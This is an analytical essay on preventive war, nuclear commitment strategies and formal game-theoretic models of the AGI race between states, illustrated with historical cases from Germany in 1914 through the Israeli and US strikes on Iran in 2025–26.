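A disarming system is built gradually, and no single satellite or interceptor makes it decisive. A state can exploit this through salami tactics, a name that *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of slicing away his rivals' parties piece by piece. The paper also quotes Schelling's account of an intrusion that begins "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then grows imperceptibly. In the earlier example, a project worth 0.4 to A would provoke B, but A might gain most of that value in steps worth 0.15 each without provoking B.

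Schelling's remedy is to divide the threat into small parts as well, so that someone who might kick a dog faces a small penalty for each step toward the dog. This works less well if the only threat available is a raid that could start a nuclear war. B could more plausibly threaten to add ten warheads for every new interceptor battery its rival builds, since it might want to add them anyway.

B's threat can deter A even if A isn't sure that B will attack. If A would gain 50 by finishing the system but lose 100 if raided, a one-in-three chance of a raid reduces its expected gain to zero. The danger is that B commits itself to attacking, but A thinks it is bluffing and builds anyway. B's commitment then takes effect, and both get the outcome they wanted to avoid. The same thing happens if A has already committed itself to finishing the system. Schelling notes that the chance of two incompatible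 commitments may discourage governments from making them.

False alarms are harder to deal with, because the features that make a commitment convincing also prevent anyone from correcting a mistake. In the example where binding reduces B's expected loss to 8, suppose B's system has a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly reporting that A has crossed the line. Over ten years, B's expected loss rises to about 15, still much better than 50. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, the loss is about 55, and B would do better to give in. A trigger for preventive attack might well be closer to the 10 percent case than a trigger based on nuclear explosions would be, because it depends on judging how far along a secret military program is.

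### Commitments that nuclear states have made

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an incoming attack but before the warheads land. The United States and Russia have both kept this option, which lets them use silo-based missiles that might not survive the attack. It is only partly a precommitment, because a national leader still has to give the order within minutes. People in the chain of command can also stop a mistake, as in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported several American missile launches and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false.

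The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. It entered service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, commanders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Moscow didn't announce the system, so it can't have deterred anyone who was unaware of it. It may have been more useful in reassuring Soviet leaders that they could wait out an ambiguous warning and still be able to retaliate.

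North Korea published its commitment in a law of September 2022, which provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. This provision is a commitment to retaliate, though the attack that triggers it could be conventional. The law also lets the leadership choose to launch a preemptive nuclear strike when it judges that an attack on itself or on important strategic targets is close.

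None of the three commits a state to attack a rival's unfinished weapon. A commitment to retaliate is easier to believe than a commitment to attack preventively, because a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has less to lose. The rival can also be fairly sure that it will be safe if it doesn't attack. A commitment to a preventive attack would take effect while B's cities were still intact, when B would most want to back out. Mutual assured AI malfunction, which Mazarr traces to a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and a co-author, would need this harder kind of commitment.

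A disarming system also undermines B's commitment to retaliate, because B may have no missiles left to launch. The Soviet Perimeter system, for example, could pass a launch order only to missiles that had survived an attack. B may therefore start to consider threatening to act earlier just as its threat to retaliate becomes less credible.

### Each side's fear of the other

Commitments that depend on warning also affect the other side's fears. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments that both want peace could frighten each other into war. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

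Schelling's numerical version gives each side 1 for peace, 0 if both attack together, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. Let P be the chance that the other side attacks for no good reason, through madness or a mechanical fault, say. Waiting is then worth (1 − P) − 0.5P, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − P). Waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5. More generally, if a successful surprise attack is worth h and suffering one is worth −h, the condition is

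P < 1 − h

Schelling found that a small P does not grow as each side considers the other's fear of its own fear, provided that both sides calculate carefully and know the risks. If P is below the limit for both, each can see that the other has no reason to attack in self-defense, and the reasoning stops there. Both attack at once if P is above the limit for either one.

A system that let A attack without suffering retaliation would raise h, A's payoff from attacking first. A can tolerate a 50 percent risk that B will attack without cause when h is 0.5, but only a 5 percent risk when h is 0.95. B's tolerance also falls as the damage from being surprised grows. Under Schelling's general rule, a side should attack when the odds that the other will attack exceed the cost of attacking by mistake divided by the cost of mistakenly waiting. So if being disarmed would be nine times as bad for B as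 starting an unnecessary war, B should attack once it puts the chance of A's attack above 10 percent.

Schelling concluded from this that a state may gain by visibly reducing its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's alarm system. He compared the rivals to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on their vault, where one partner should buy the other a padlock if he can't afford his own.

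Fear compounds when governments rely on fallible warning systems. A system that reacts to weaker evidence misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. If B becomes more worried, it makes its system more sensitive. That raises the risk of a mistaken attack on A, which may then make its own system more sensitive. Suppose each side starts with a 1 percent risk of attacking by mistake and adds half of the other's risk to its own. The risks settle at 2 percent each. If each side adds nine tenths of the other's risk, they settle at 10 percent, and if each adds all of it, they keep rising. In Schelling's model, the risks can also either settle or keep rising, although he allows that a side might sometimes respond by making its system less sensitive.

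Forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to respond to every alarm. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling recommended such forces partly as protection against accidental war. If A completed a disarming first-strike capability, B would lose that protection, even if A never intended to strike.

### Formal models of the AI race

Economists have recently modeled the race for AGI with similar tools, though in most of these models the states compete to finish first and cannot attack each other. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, uses "preemption" to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. Two states compete for a prize worth V. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

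leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region," because states in it rush to deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off.

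If I is 10, π is 0.5 and D is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. If D rises to 1,000, the upper end rises to 1,020 and the lower end stays at 20. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the race more irrational but doesn't slow it.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. There, π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and a government that waits can expect to survive. The threshold for attacking becomes

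V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

D counts here because a government brings the catastrophe on itself only by attacking. With the same costs and a one-in-ten chance of a clean strike, the prize would have to exceed 1,000 to justify an attack. The formula implies that nuclear restraint depends on π staying low, since at a 99 percent chance of success the threshold falls to about 11. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a short policy essay, uses the suicide region to argue that the logic of mutual destruction breaks down in an AGI race. But on Tan's own formula, it would also break down without AGI if a disarming strike were nearly sure to work.

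Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reached a more hopeful result at RAND. Each of two countries chooses between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The winner gets W and the loser gets a smaller but still positive amount L. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost s. A careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

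(0.5 − x)(W − L) > s

This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off with mutual restraint but neither will choose restraint. With W at 100, L at 20 and x at 0.3, the dilemma holds when the shared cost is below 16. Above 16, the countries face a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

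Tan attributes the two papers' apparent disagreement about whether fear of catastrophe can restrain a race to timing. The RAND game takes place before the race, while his own takes the rival's acceleration for granted. The RAND payoffs support this explanation. Once the other country accelerates, a country suffers the shared loss s whichever pace it chooses, so s doesn't affect its choice in that game either. Whether fear can restrain a race therefore depends on whether each state still thinks it can influence the other's choice.

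In a repeated version of the model, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn smaller returns from AI until it does. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems distant, so cooperation that works early could fail as AGI gets closer. If s is 7 in the example above and AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving, the careful pace has to earn only 1 more per round than acceleration. If the chance is one in two, the careful pace has to earn 9 more.

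Tan expects a similar effect from monitoring, which would calm the early race but might cause a last-minute sprint if the trailing state learned that its rival was nearly done. In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, perfect visibility brings peace. The results differ largely because the watching state in their model can attack the project, which discourages the rival from starting it, while the one in Tan's can only deploy an unsafe AI of its own.

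*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include attacks. Root's first model is a single round between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most growth, but each prefers to sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Repetition worsens competition here, while patience can support restraint in the RAND model above, so repeated dealings don't reliably help.

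These models treat the two sides as equals for simplicity, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) distinguishes a frontrunner from a laggard. The frontrunner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard has a reason to cut corners to catch up.

### If the loser can retaliate

Tan's low threshold for deployment depends on the loser being helpless. Suppose that B still has a secure second strike after A deploys a safe AGI, and that A expects to lose R to retaliation if it tries to use its advantage to dominate B. Only the winner suffers this loss, so it doesn't cancel, and the threshold rises from I/π to I/π + R. If R is 100, the threshold in the example rises from 20 to 120, and A would no longer have reason to deploy for a modest prize. The size of the AI catastrophe still cancels because both states suffer it equally. The threshold for a positive expected value also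 rises by R, so the suicide region would be just as wide, running from 120 to 220 instead of from 20 to 120.

Retaliation would be credible here only if B had little left to lose, which again raises the commitment problem. A could weaken B's motive by sharing the gains. In Tan's model with the same numbers, a promise to give the loser about 45 percent of the prize, if believed, raises the threshold to the level best for the two countries together.

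The RAND prisoner's dilemma doesn't require the loser to be helpless, since L is positive and acceleration can be worthwhile whenever W is sufficiently above L. Retaliation that reduced the winner's prize from 100 to 60 would lower the shared cost needed to make restraint stable from 16 to 8. If losing meant subjugation, with L at −100 and the prize at 100, the required cost would rise from 16 to 40. Debs and Monteiro's results don't depend on a helpless loser either, and in their model greater costs of war make B less willing to attack. Schelling's argument about fallible warning also applies to states that can retaliate, provided that striking first still gives some advantage.

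The winner of an AGI race might not get everything. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves open whether an early lead would last or bring only temporary gains. Even if A's research lead lasted, B could still retaliate until A had built the disarming system.

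## Attacks on rivals that were growing stronger

In the models, a state attacks when the coming shift in power looks large, fast and hard to undo, and the losses from fighting look bearable. Since 1914, several governments have attacked, or prepared to attack, for similar reasons. The earlier attackers expected to fall behind, like B in the running example, while nearly all the recent ones were far ahead and wanted to stay there.

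### Germany and Russia, 1914

Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia, so its plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. But Russia was becoming able to mobilize faster. French loans were paying for railways toward the German border, and an army program that became law in July 1914 would have enlarged Russia's peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. In the late spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. Moltke saw no alternative to a preventive war while Germany still had a good chance of winning.

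The Germans knew a lot about the build-up, since loans, budgets and railways are hard to hide, but they misjudged how much time they had. Russian armies entered East Prussia in mid-August 1914, less than three weeks after Russia mobilized and years before the program was due to finish. Germany's chance to attack before Russia became too strong may already have been slipping away when Moltke spoke. Russia and France could respond with millions of soldiers, and Britain with a naval blockade. Germany defeated Russia, the rival it feared, which signed a separate peace in March 1918. Eight months later Germany lost the war in the west, after about two million of its soldiers had died.

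Historians still disagree about whether fear of Russia was the real motive. Much of the evidence is retrospective. Jagow wrote down Moltke's remarks after the war, when fear was easier to defend as a motive than ambition. In 1918, after leaving office, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor in 1914, conceded that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense." Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders wanted a war to dominate Europe and had been considering one since at least December 1912. Other historians think German leaders took a calculated risk, hoping for a quick Austrian victory over Serbia but accepting a wider war because they expected a later one to be worse. Christopher Clark divides responsibility among all the great powers.

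The political scientist Levy considers power the main issue in a preventive war and the specific quarrel secondary. By that standard, 1914 is a mixed case. Moltke had already urged war "the sooner the better" in 1912, but war did not begin until the assassination at Sarajevo had created a specific quarrel.

### Japan and the United States, 1941

In July 1940 the US Congress voted to enlarge the navy by more than two thirds. Japan's fleet was about 70 percent as large as the American one in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944. After Japan occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off oil exports, which had supplied about four fifths of Japan's oil. Japan's stocks would last roughly two years in peacetime, or a year and a half in war.

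The American naval program alone would have left Japan two or three years in which to attack. The embargo, which Washington used to restrain Japan, gave it a reason to attack sooner, because the Japanese fleet would run out of fuel before most of the new American ships arrived. Historians disagree about whether President Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo or his officials turned a partial freeze into one.

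Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, fortify a ring of islands and make the war so difficult that Washington would settle. They did not expect to conquer the United States, and they knew a long war might go very badly because the American economy was several times larger than their own. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor in July that he was not sure of winning. Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the raid on Pearl Harbor, had promised only six months or a year of success. Japan's leaders attacked despite the poor odds because they thought it would be worse to withdraw from China and depend on American goodwill for fuel.

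Japan's raid on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, sank or damaged eight battleships, six of which later returned to service. It missed the aircraft carriers, which were at sea, and left the fuel tanks intact. Japan had conquered the Dutch East Indies by March 1942. It lost four carriers at Midway in June and surrendered in 1945.

Historians also dispute how far this was a preventive war. The fleet ratios fit the preventive account well, but some put more weight on the Japanese army's refusal to give up its conquests in China. Without that refusal there might have been no embargo, and the American naval program would have mattered much less.

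### Egypt and the Dimona reactor, 1966–67

Of the states that were behind their rivals in these cases, only Egypt considered attacking an unfinished nuclear weapons program. In 1966 President Gamal Abdel Nasser said several times that Egypt would wage a preventive war if Israel set out to build nuclear weapons. Israel's reactor at Dimona had been running for a few years. American visitors had found no proof of weapons work there, and Nasser's government didn't know how close Israel was to having a bomb.

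Egyptian aircraft flew over Israel's Dimona reactor on May 17 and May 26, 1967, during the crisis that led to the Six-Day War. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Egypt had plans to destroy the reactor during that crisis, possibly with Soviet help. Egyptian commanders prepared an air offensive for late May, but Nasser called it off. Israel attacked on June 5 and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

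Most historians trace the 1967 crisis to a false Soviet report that Israeli troops were massing against Syria, and to Nasser's need to look like the leader of the Arab world. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez have argued that Moscow and Cairo provoked the war in order to destroy the Dimona reactor, but few specialists agree, and Dimona was probably not the cause. Egyptian flights over the reactor did make Israeli commanders fear for it, which gave them one more reason not to wait. Preparing a preventive attack can therefore give the target a reason to attack preemptively.

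Egypt may also have misjudged how Israel could retaliate. The historian Avner Cohen has concluded that Israeli engineers hurriedly assembled one or two crude nuclear devices in the days before the war. If so, a raid meant to stop Israel from building a bomb would have hit a country that already had one.

### The Begin doctrine

In 1981 Israel was ahead of Iraq, with an undeclared nuclear arsenal, and wanted to remain the only country in the region with one. Iraq was building the Osirak reactor near Baghdad with French help. Fuhrmann reports that Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear facilities to Iran in 1977, but Iran did not agree. Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and within days Iran bombed the reactor but did little damage. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on June 7, 1981.

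Prime Minister Menachem Begin expected Iraq to produce several bombs, and Fuhrmann quotes him as saying, "Then, this country and this people would have been lost." Begin announced that Israel would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. His government wanted to strike before Iraq's reactor started up, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Critics pointed out that an election was three weeks away. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services had opposed the raid.

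Iraq could do little in reply to the raid on its Osirak reactor because it was fighting Iran. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The raid's long-term effect is much less clear. Osirak was under international safeguards, and later evidence suggests that Iraq meant to use it to learn skills for some future, uninspected reactor, not to make plutonium for bombs there. After the raid, Saddam Hussein's government secretly began a larger and more determined weapons program, which was close to success when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq would have wanted a bomb anyway and, without the raid, would have had a working reactor to help it. According to Fuhrmann, American aircraft didn't attack some Iraqi nuclear plants during the 1991 war because the United States didn't know that they existed or where they were.

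Syria built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Israel bombed it in September 2007 before it began operating. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush was confident that the bombing would succeed but declined, because attacking a sovereign country without warning "would create severe blowback." American intelligence agencies were sure that the building was a reactor but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. Syria had missiles with chemical warheads and a powerful ally in Hezbollah, so Israel said nothing in public, which let President Bashar al-Assad avoid responding. Syria bulldozed the site and, as far as anyone knows, didn't try again.

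The Begin doctrine resembles the advance commitments that Schelling analyzed, but it did not deter Syria, which knew what had happened to Iraq and still built a reactor at al Kibar, presumably hoping that Israel wouldn't find it. Israel also applied the doctrine selectively. It did not attack Algeria's reactor, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the two countries never having fought a major war. The doctrine may have discouraged other governments from starting similar projects, but such successes would be very hard to detect.

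Both raids also had an unusually simple target. Iraq and Syria each depended on one main facility, as Fuhrmann points out, and neither was about to build a weapon. Allied attacks on the Norwegian plant that supplied Nazi Germany with heavy water show how hard it can be to stop a program even when it depends on one plant. British commandos failed in 1942, a heavy air raid in November 1943 deprived the Germans of only a few months' production, and saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water in 1944. B's raid on A's disarming system would have to deal with many radar sites and interceptor fields.

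### The invasion of Iraq, 2003

The United States could have defeated Iraq at almost any time after 1991, but it became less willing to wait, above all after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Political Violence at a Glance classes the 2003 invasion as a preventive war over nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but could build one by the end of the decade, or within a year if it bought the material abroad. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. The United States invaded later that month. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

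The administration thought Iraq might use chemical or biological weapons against the invading troops but judged the risk acceptable. The invasion overthrew Saddam in three weeks but gained no time, because there was no program left to stop. The war that followed lasted until 2011 and killed about 4,500 American service members and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

Debs and Monteiro attribute the invasion of Iraq to uncertainty about a hidden weapons build-up. One objection is that senior US officials were convinced that Iraq was building weapons, and better evidence might not have changed their minds. The model also assumes that a government can estimate the losses and expense of a war, but the US government paid little attention to governing Iraq afterwards. Other accounts emphasize a wish to spread democracy or to display American power after 2001.

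Saddam's years of obstructing inspectors are also puzzling, because he had so little to hide. He may have wanted Iran and his opponents at home to believe that he still had the weapons. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, suggests that he may also have underestimated the danger of defiance because he expected the United States to respond to obstruction as it had in December 1998, when it bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox.

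Schram builds a model around limited attacks of this kind, which he calls "hassling." A rising state chooses how much to invest in a new weapon without knowing exactly how well its rival can disrupt the project. If 10 percent more investment makes war 10 percent more likely, the rising state may hold back. If the rival gets better at limited strikes, so that 90 percent more investment makes war only 10 percent more likely, the rising state may go ahead. Getting better at limited strikes can therefore leave the rival worse off. In the running example, if B became good at small-scale sabotage, A might stop fearing a larger attack and build faster. Schram's account of Saddam is plausible but hard to confirm, since fear of Iran would have produced much the same behavior.

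### Iran, June 2025 to December 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders on June 13, 2025, and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites nine days later. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) yardstick by which that was enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

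Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, said during the fighting that his agency had found no sign of an active, systematic plan to build one. Both statements are on the public record, and *Bombs that pushed Iran across the rubicon*, an article in the Tehran Times, a paper close to the Iranian state, bases its case against the war on them. Israel's government feared that Iran could build a weapon quickly if it changed its mind.

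Iran was also unusually weak in 2025. Israel had destroyed many of Iran's air defenses in October 2024 and badly damaged Iran's ally Hezbollah, and Assad had fallen that December. Iran could have recovered from much of this over time. The attackers' window therefore depended on Iran's temporary weakness at least as much as on its nuclear progress.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the highly enriched uranium survived, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Iran then kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. By February 2026 the agency could say nothing about the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The agency had planned to visit a newly declared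 enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 it still didn't know exactly where the plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attack set back Iran's capacity to enrich but made what remained much harder to monitor. In Debs and Monteiro's model, poorer detection makes mistaken attacks more common.

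President Trump said after the 2025 strikes that they had "obliterated" the program. In February 2026 he said that Iran had restarted it, and on February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The early success in 2025 seems to have made the decision to attack again easier. Amir Avivi, an Israeli reserve general, told JNS (*Six months on, Israel waiting in the wings*) that Israel's rapid destruction of Iran's air defenses had persuaded the Americans that "it can be done."

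The motives for the second attack went well beyond prevention. According to Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, Trump's aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missiles to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed Iran's air force, navy, missile launchers and weapons factories, but not its nuclear program, in remarks quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*. JNS reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to help Iranians overthrow their government.

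Iran's reply was also much heavier than in 2025, when it had answered the American bombing with one announced missile salvo at a base in Qatar. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026), which carries CBS News reporting, quotes a US Army report that called the opening bombardment of American bases the "most intense sustained aerial attack" on US forces since World War II. American and allied forces intercepted most of it, but an undetected drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Iran also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel shortage. By October the war had killed 21 American service members and over a thousand Iranian civilians, by Homeland Security News Wire's count. A month earlier, Ynet's *US intelligence* reported American assessments that Iran had grown more confident in its ability to do damage and keep fighting.

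Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimated that the nuclear program had been delayed by three to five years, but noted that the uranium was still there. That estimate is hard to rely on when nobody outside Iran can check the stockpile. An interim agreement on June 17 would have addressed the stockpile by requiring Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. In November, a deputy foreign minister ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until the war had "permanently ended" (CBS News, *Live Updates*).

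CBS News reported on December 4, 2026, that Iran was still refusing to reopen the strait until the other side met seven conditions, and that the United States was still blockading Iranian ports. It also reported that Trump was saying new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. Avivi gives Israel one to two years to act because he expects American support to last only while Trump is in office, so his deadline can't be worked out from estimates of Iran's centrifuges.

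### Which targets had nuclear weapons

| Attack or plan | Did the attacker have nuclear weapons? | Did the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914; Japan, 1941 | None existed | None existed |
| Egypt's plan against Dimona, 1967 | No | Possibly one or two crude devices |
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | Yes, undeclared | No |
| Israel against Syria, 2007 | Yes, undeclared | No |
| United States against Iraq, 2003 | Yes | No |
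| Israel and United States against Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | No |

None of the countries attacked in these cases could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The only intended target that might have was Israel in 1967, but Egypt didn't carry out its planned attack. Every attack in the table since 1945 was by a nuclear power on a country without nuclear weapons, which is almost the reverse of B's position.

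Fuhrmann's longer list includes attackers without nuclear weapons, such as Iran at Osirak in 1980, but only one attack on a country that had them. In that attack, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, when Israel certainly had nuclear weapons, and missed by a wide margin. But Iraq was already losing a war against the United States and its allies and was trying to draw Israel into it, not to stop Israel from growing stronger. Libya had wanted to hit Dimona after the Osirak raid, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help.

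### Counting wars and attacks

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 interstate wars since 1816 and found only three (under 5 percent) that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War. His count measures preemption, so it reveals little about how often states attacked because a rival was growing stronger. It also depends on assigning each war a main cause. Reiter counts the First World War as preemptive, although Moltke's argument in the spring of 1914 was preventive. Counts that include both preemptive and preventive wars are much higher, between 19 and 33 percent of 79 major wars since Napoleon, depending on how strictly one reads the evidence.

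Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do either if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if their foreign policies diverged.

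Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for earlier violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A later team reran the original data and code and got the same numbers, according to a record of the reproduction. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure in these data, but its size could be modest or enormous. Rerunning the same data can't show whether Fuhrmann and Kreps missed cases or misjudged which plans were serious.

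Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attacks on nuclear programs. This finding doesn't apply to nuclear-armed rivals, because the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, and the retaliation in question was conventional. Several of the attacks, such as those on the Norwegian plant and on Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr, also took place during wars already under way, when the attacker had less to lose by adding a target.

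Even for conventional retaliation, the finding needs care, because a statistical test that groups considered attacks with actual ones can miss a factor that mainly stops governments from carrying out attacks they have already planned. According to Fuhrmann's own case histories, fear of the military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing North Korea, and India gave up a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta partly because it feared international condemnation. Both cases count as serious consideration, so the test groups them with actual attacks.

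Preventive war depends on what leaders expect, but most data record only what has happened. To address this problem, Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, built a statistical model to forecast states' future power and used its forecasts to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against another. When a state's expected chance of winning rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. This supports Fearon's and Powell's mechanism across many pairs of states. However, leaders may have expected something quite different from what the model forecast. A model trained on measurable resources would also have trouble predicting a breakthrough in weapons technology.

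Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear weapons programs with the start of militarized conflicts and found support for the idea that rivals use the time before a program is finished to settle disputes, by force if necessary. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub found that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal. Transitions in which a rising state approaches and passes its rival were not especially dangerous, contrary to a long-held view. Schub's result fits the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran. It fits Germany and Japan less well, since both attacked opponents whose coalitions or economies they had reason to fear.

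### What a count of attacks leaves out

Counting attacks understates how often states were tempted to attack. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state never starts a project that is sure to provoke an attack, so the cases in which its rival would have been most tempted to attack can be missing from the count.

Counting attacks on weapons programs can greatly understate how many governments were willing to attack. Suppose 100 governments each want a weapon that would threaten a rival. Fifty give up the idea because they are sure, correctly, that the rival would attack. The other fifty build the weapon. Forty of their rivals tolerate it, and ten attack. In total, 60 of the 100 rivals were willing to attack, but a historian who studies only the fifty programs finds an attack in 20 percent of them and concludes that preventive attack is fairly rare.

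Abandoned plans leave more evidence than deterred projects, though it often takes decades to emerge. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved plans for a strike on Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but the United States did not take up the idea. If the Soviets had not asked for help, the plan might have stayed in their files. Democracies with open archives and former officials who talk freely probably look more tempted to attack than closed governments simply because more of their abandoned plans become public.

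A list of "considered" attacks can also overstate how close governments came to attacking. Military staffs plan for many wars that their governments do not want to fight, and officials who mention a military option may only want to frighten the other side into a deal.

The absence of preventive attacks on nuclear-armed rivals is ambiguous in the same way. Fear of retaliation may have held governments back, or few may have wanted to attack in the first place. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need cases in which a nuclear state discussed attacking another and left records of why it didn't.

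## Nuclear rivals that did not strike while they could

Four episodes left records of this kind: the American monopoly and lead over the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1954, the Berlin crisis of 1961, American planning against China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and Soviet threats against China in 1969. In each, the government considering an attack was far ahead, so these windows resemble A's in the running example more than B's. Not all the episodes were purely nuclear rivalries, since the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb until August 1949 and China had none until October 1964. But both had large armies near places the United States had promised to defend.

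### The American monopoly and lead, 1945–54

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. According to the historian Gentile, such ideas became widespread, but leaders tended to express them cryptically because the ideas offended an American ideal of never attacking first.

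The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. Holloway recounts that a committee asked by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess an atomic offensive reported in May 1949 that attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee expected them to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe, so Moscow could have retaliated even before it had a bomb.

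By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbors on merchant ships. Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the main argument for acting soon, that American superiority would never be greater. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called on the country to consider "a war of aggression for peace." Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, said he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week." The Air Force suspended Anderson, the State Department disowned Matthews's speech, and President Truman told a radio audience that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators."

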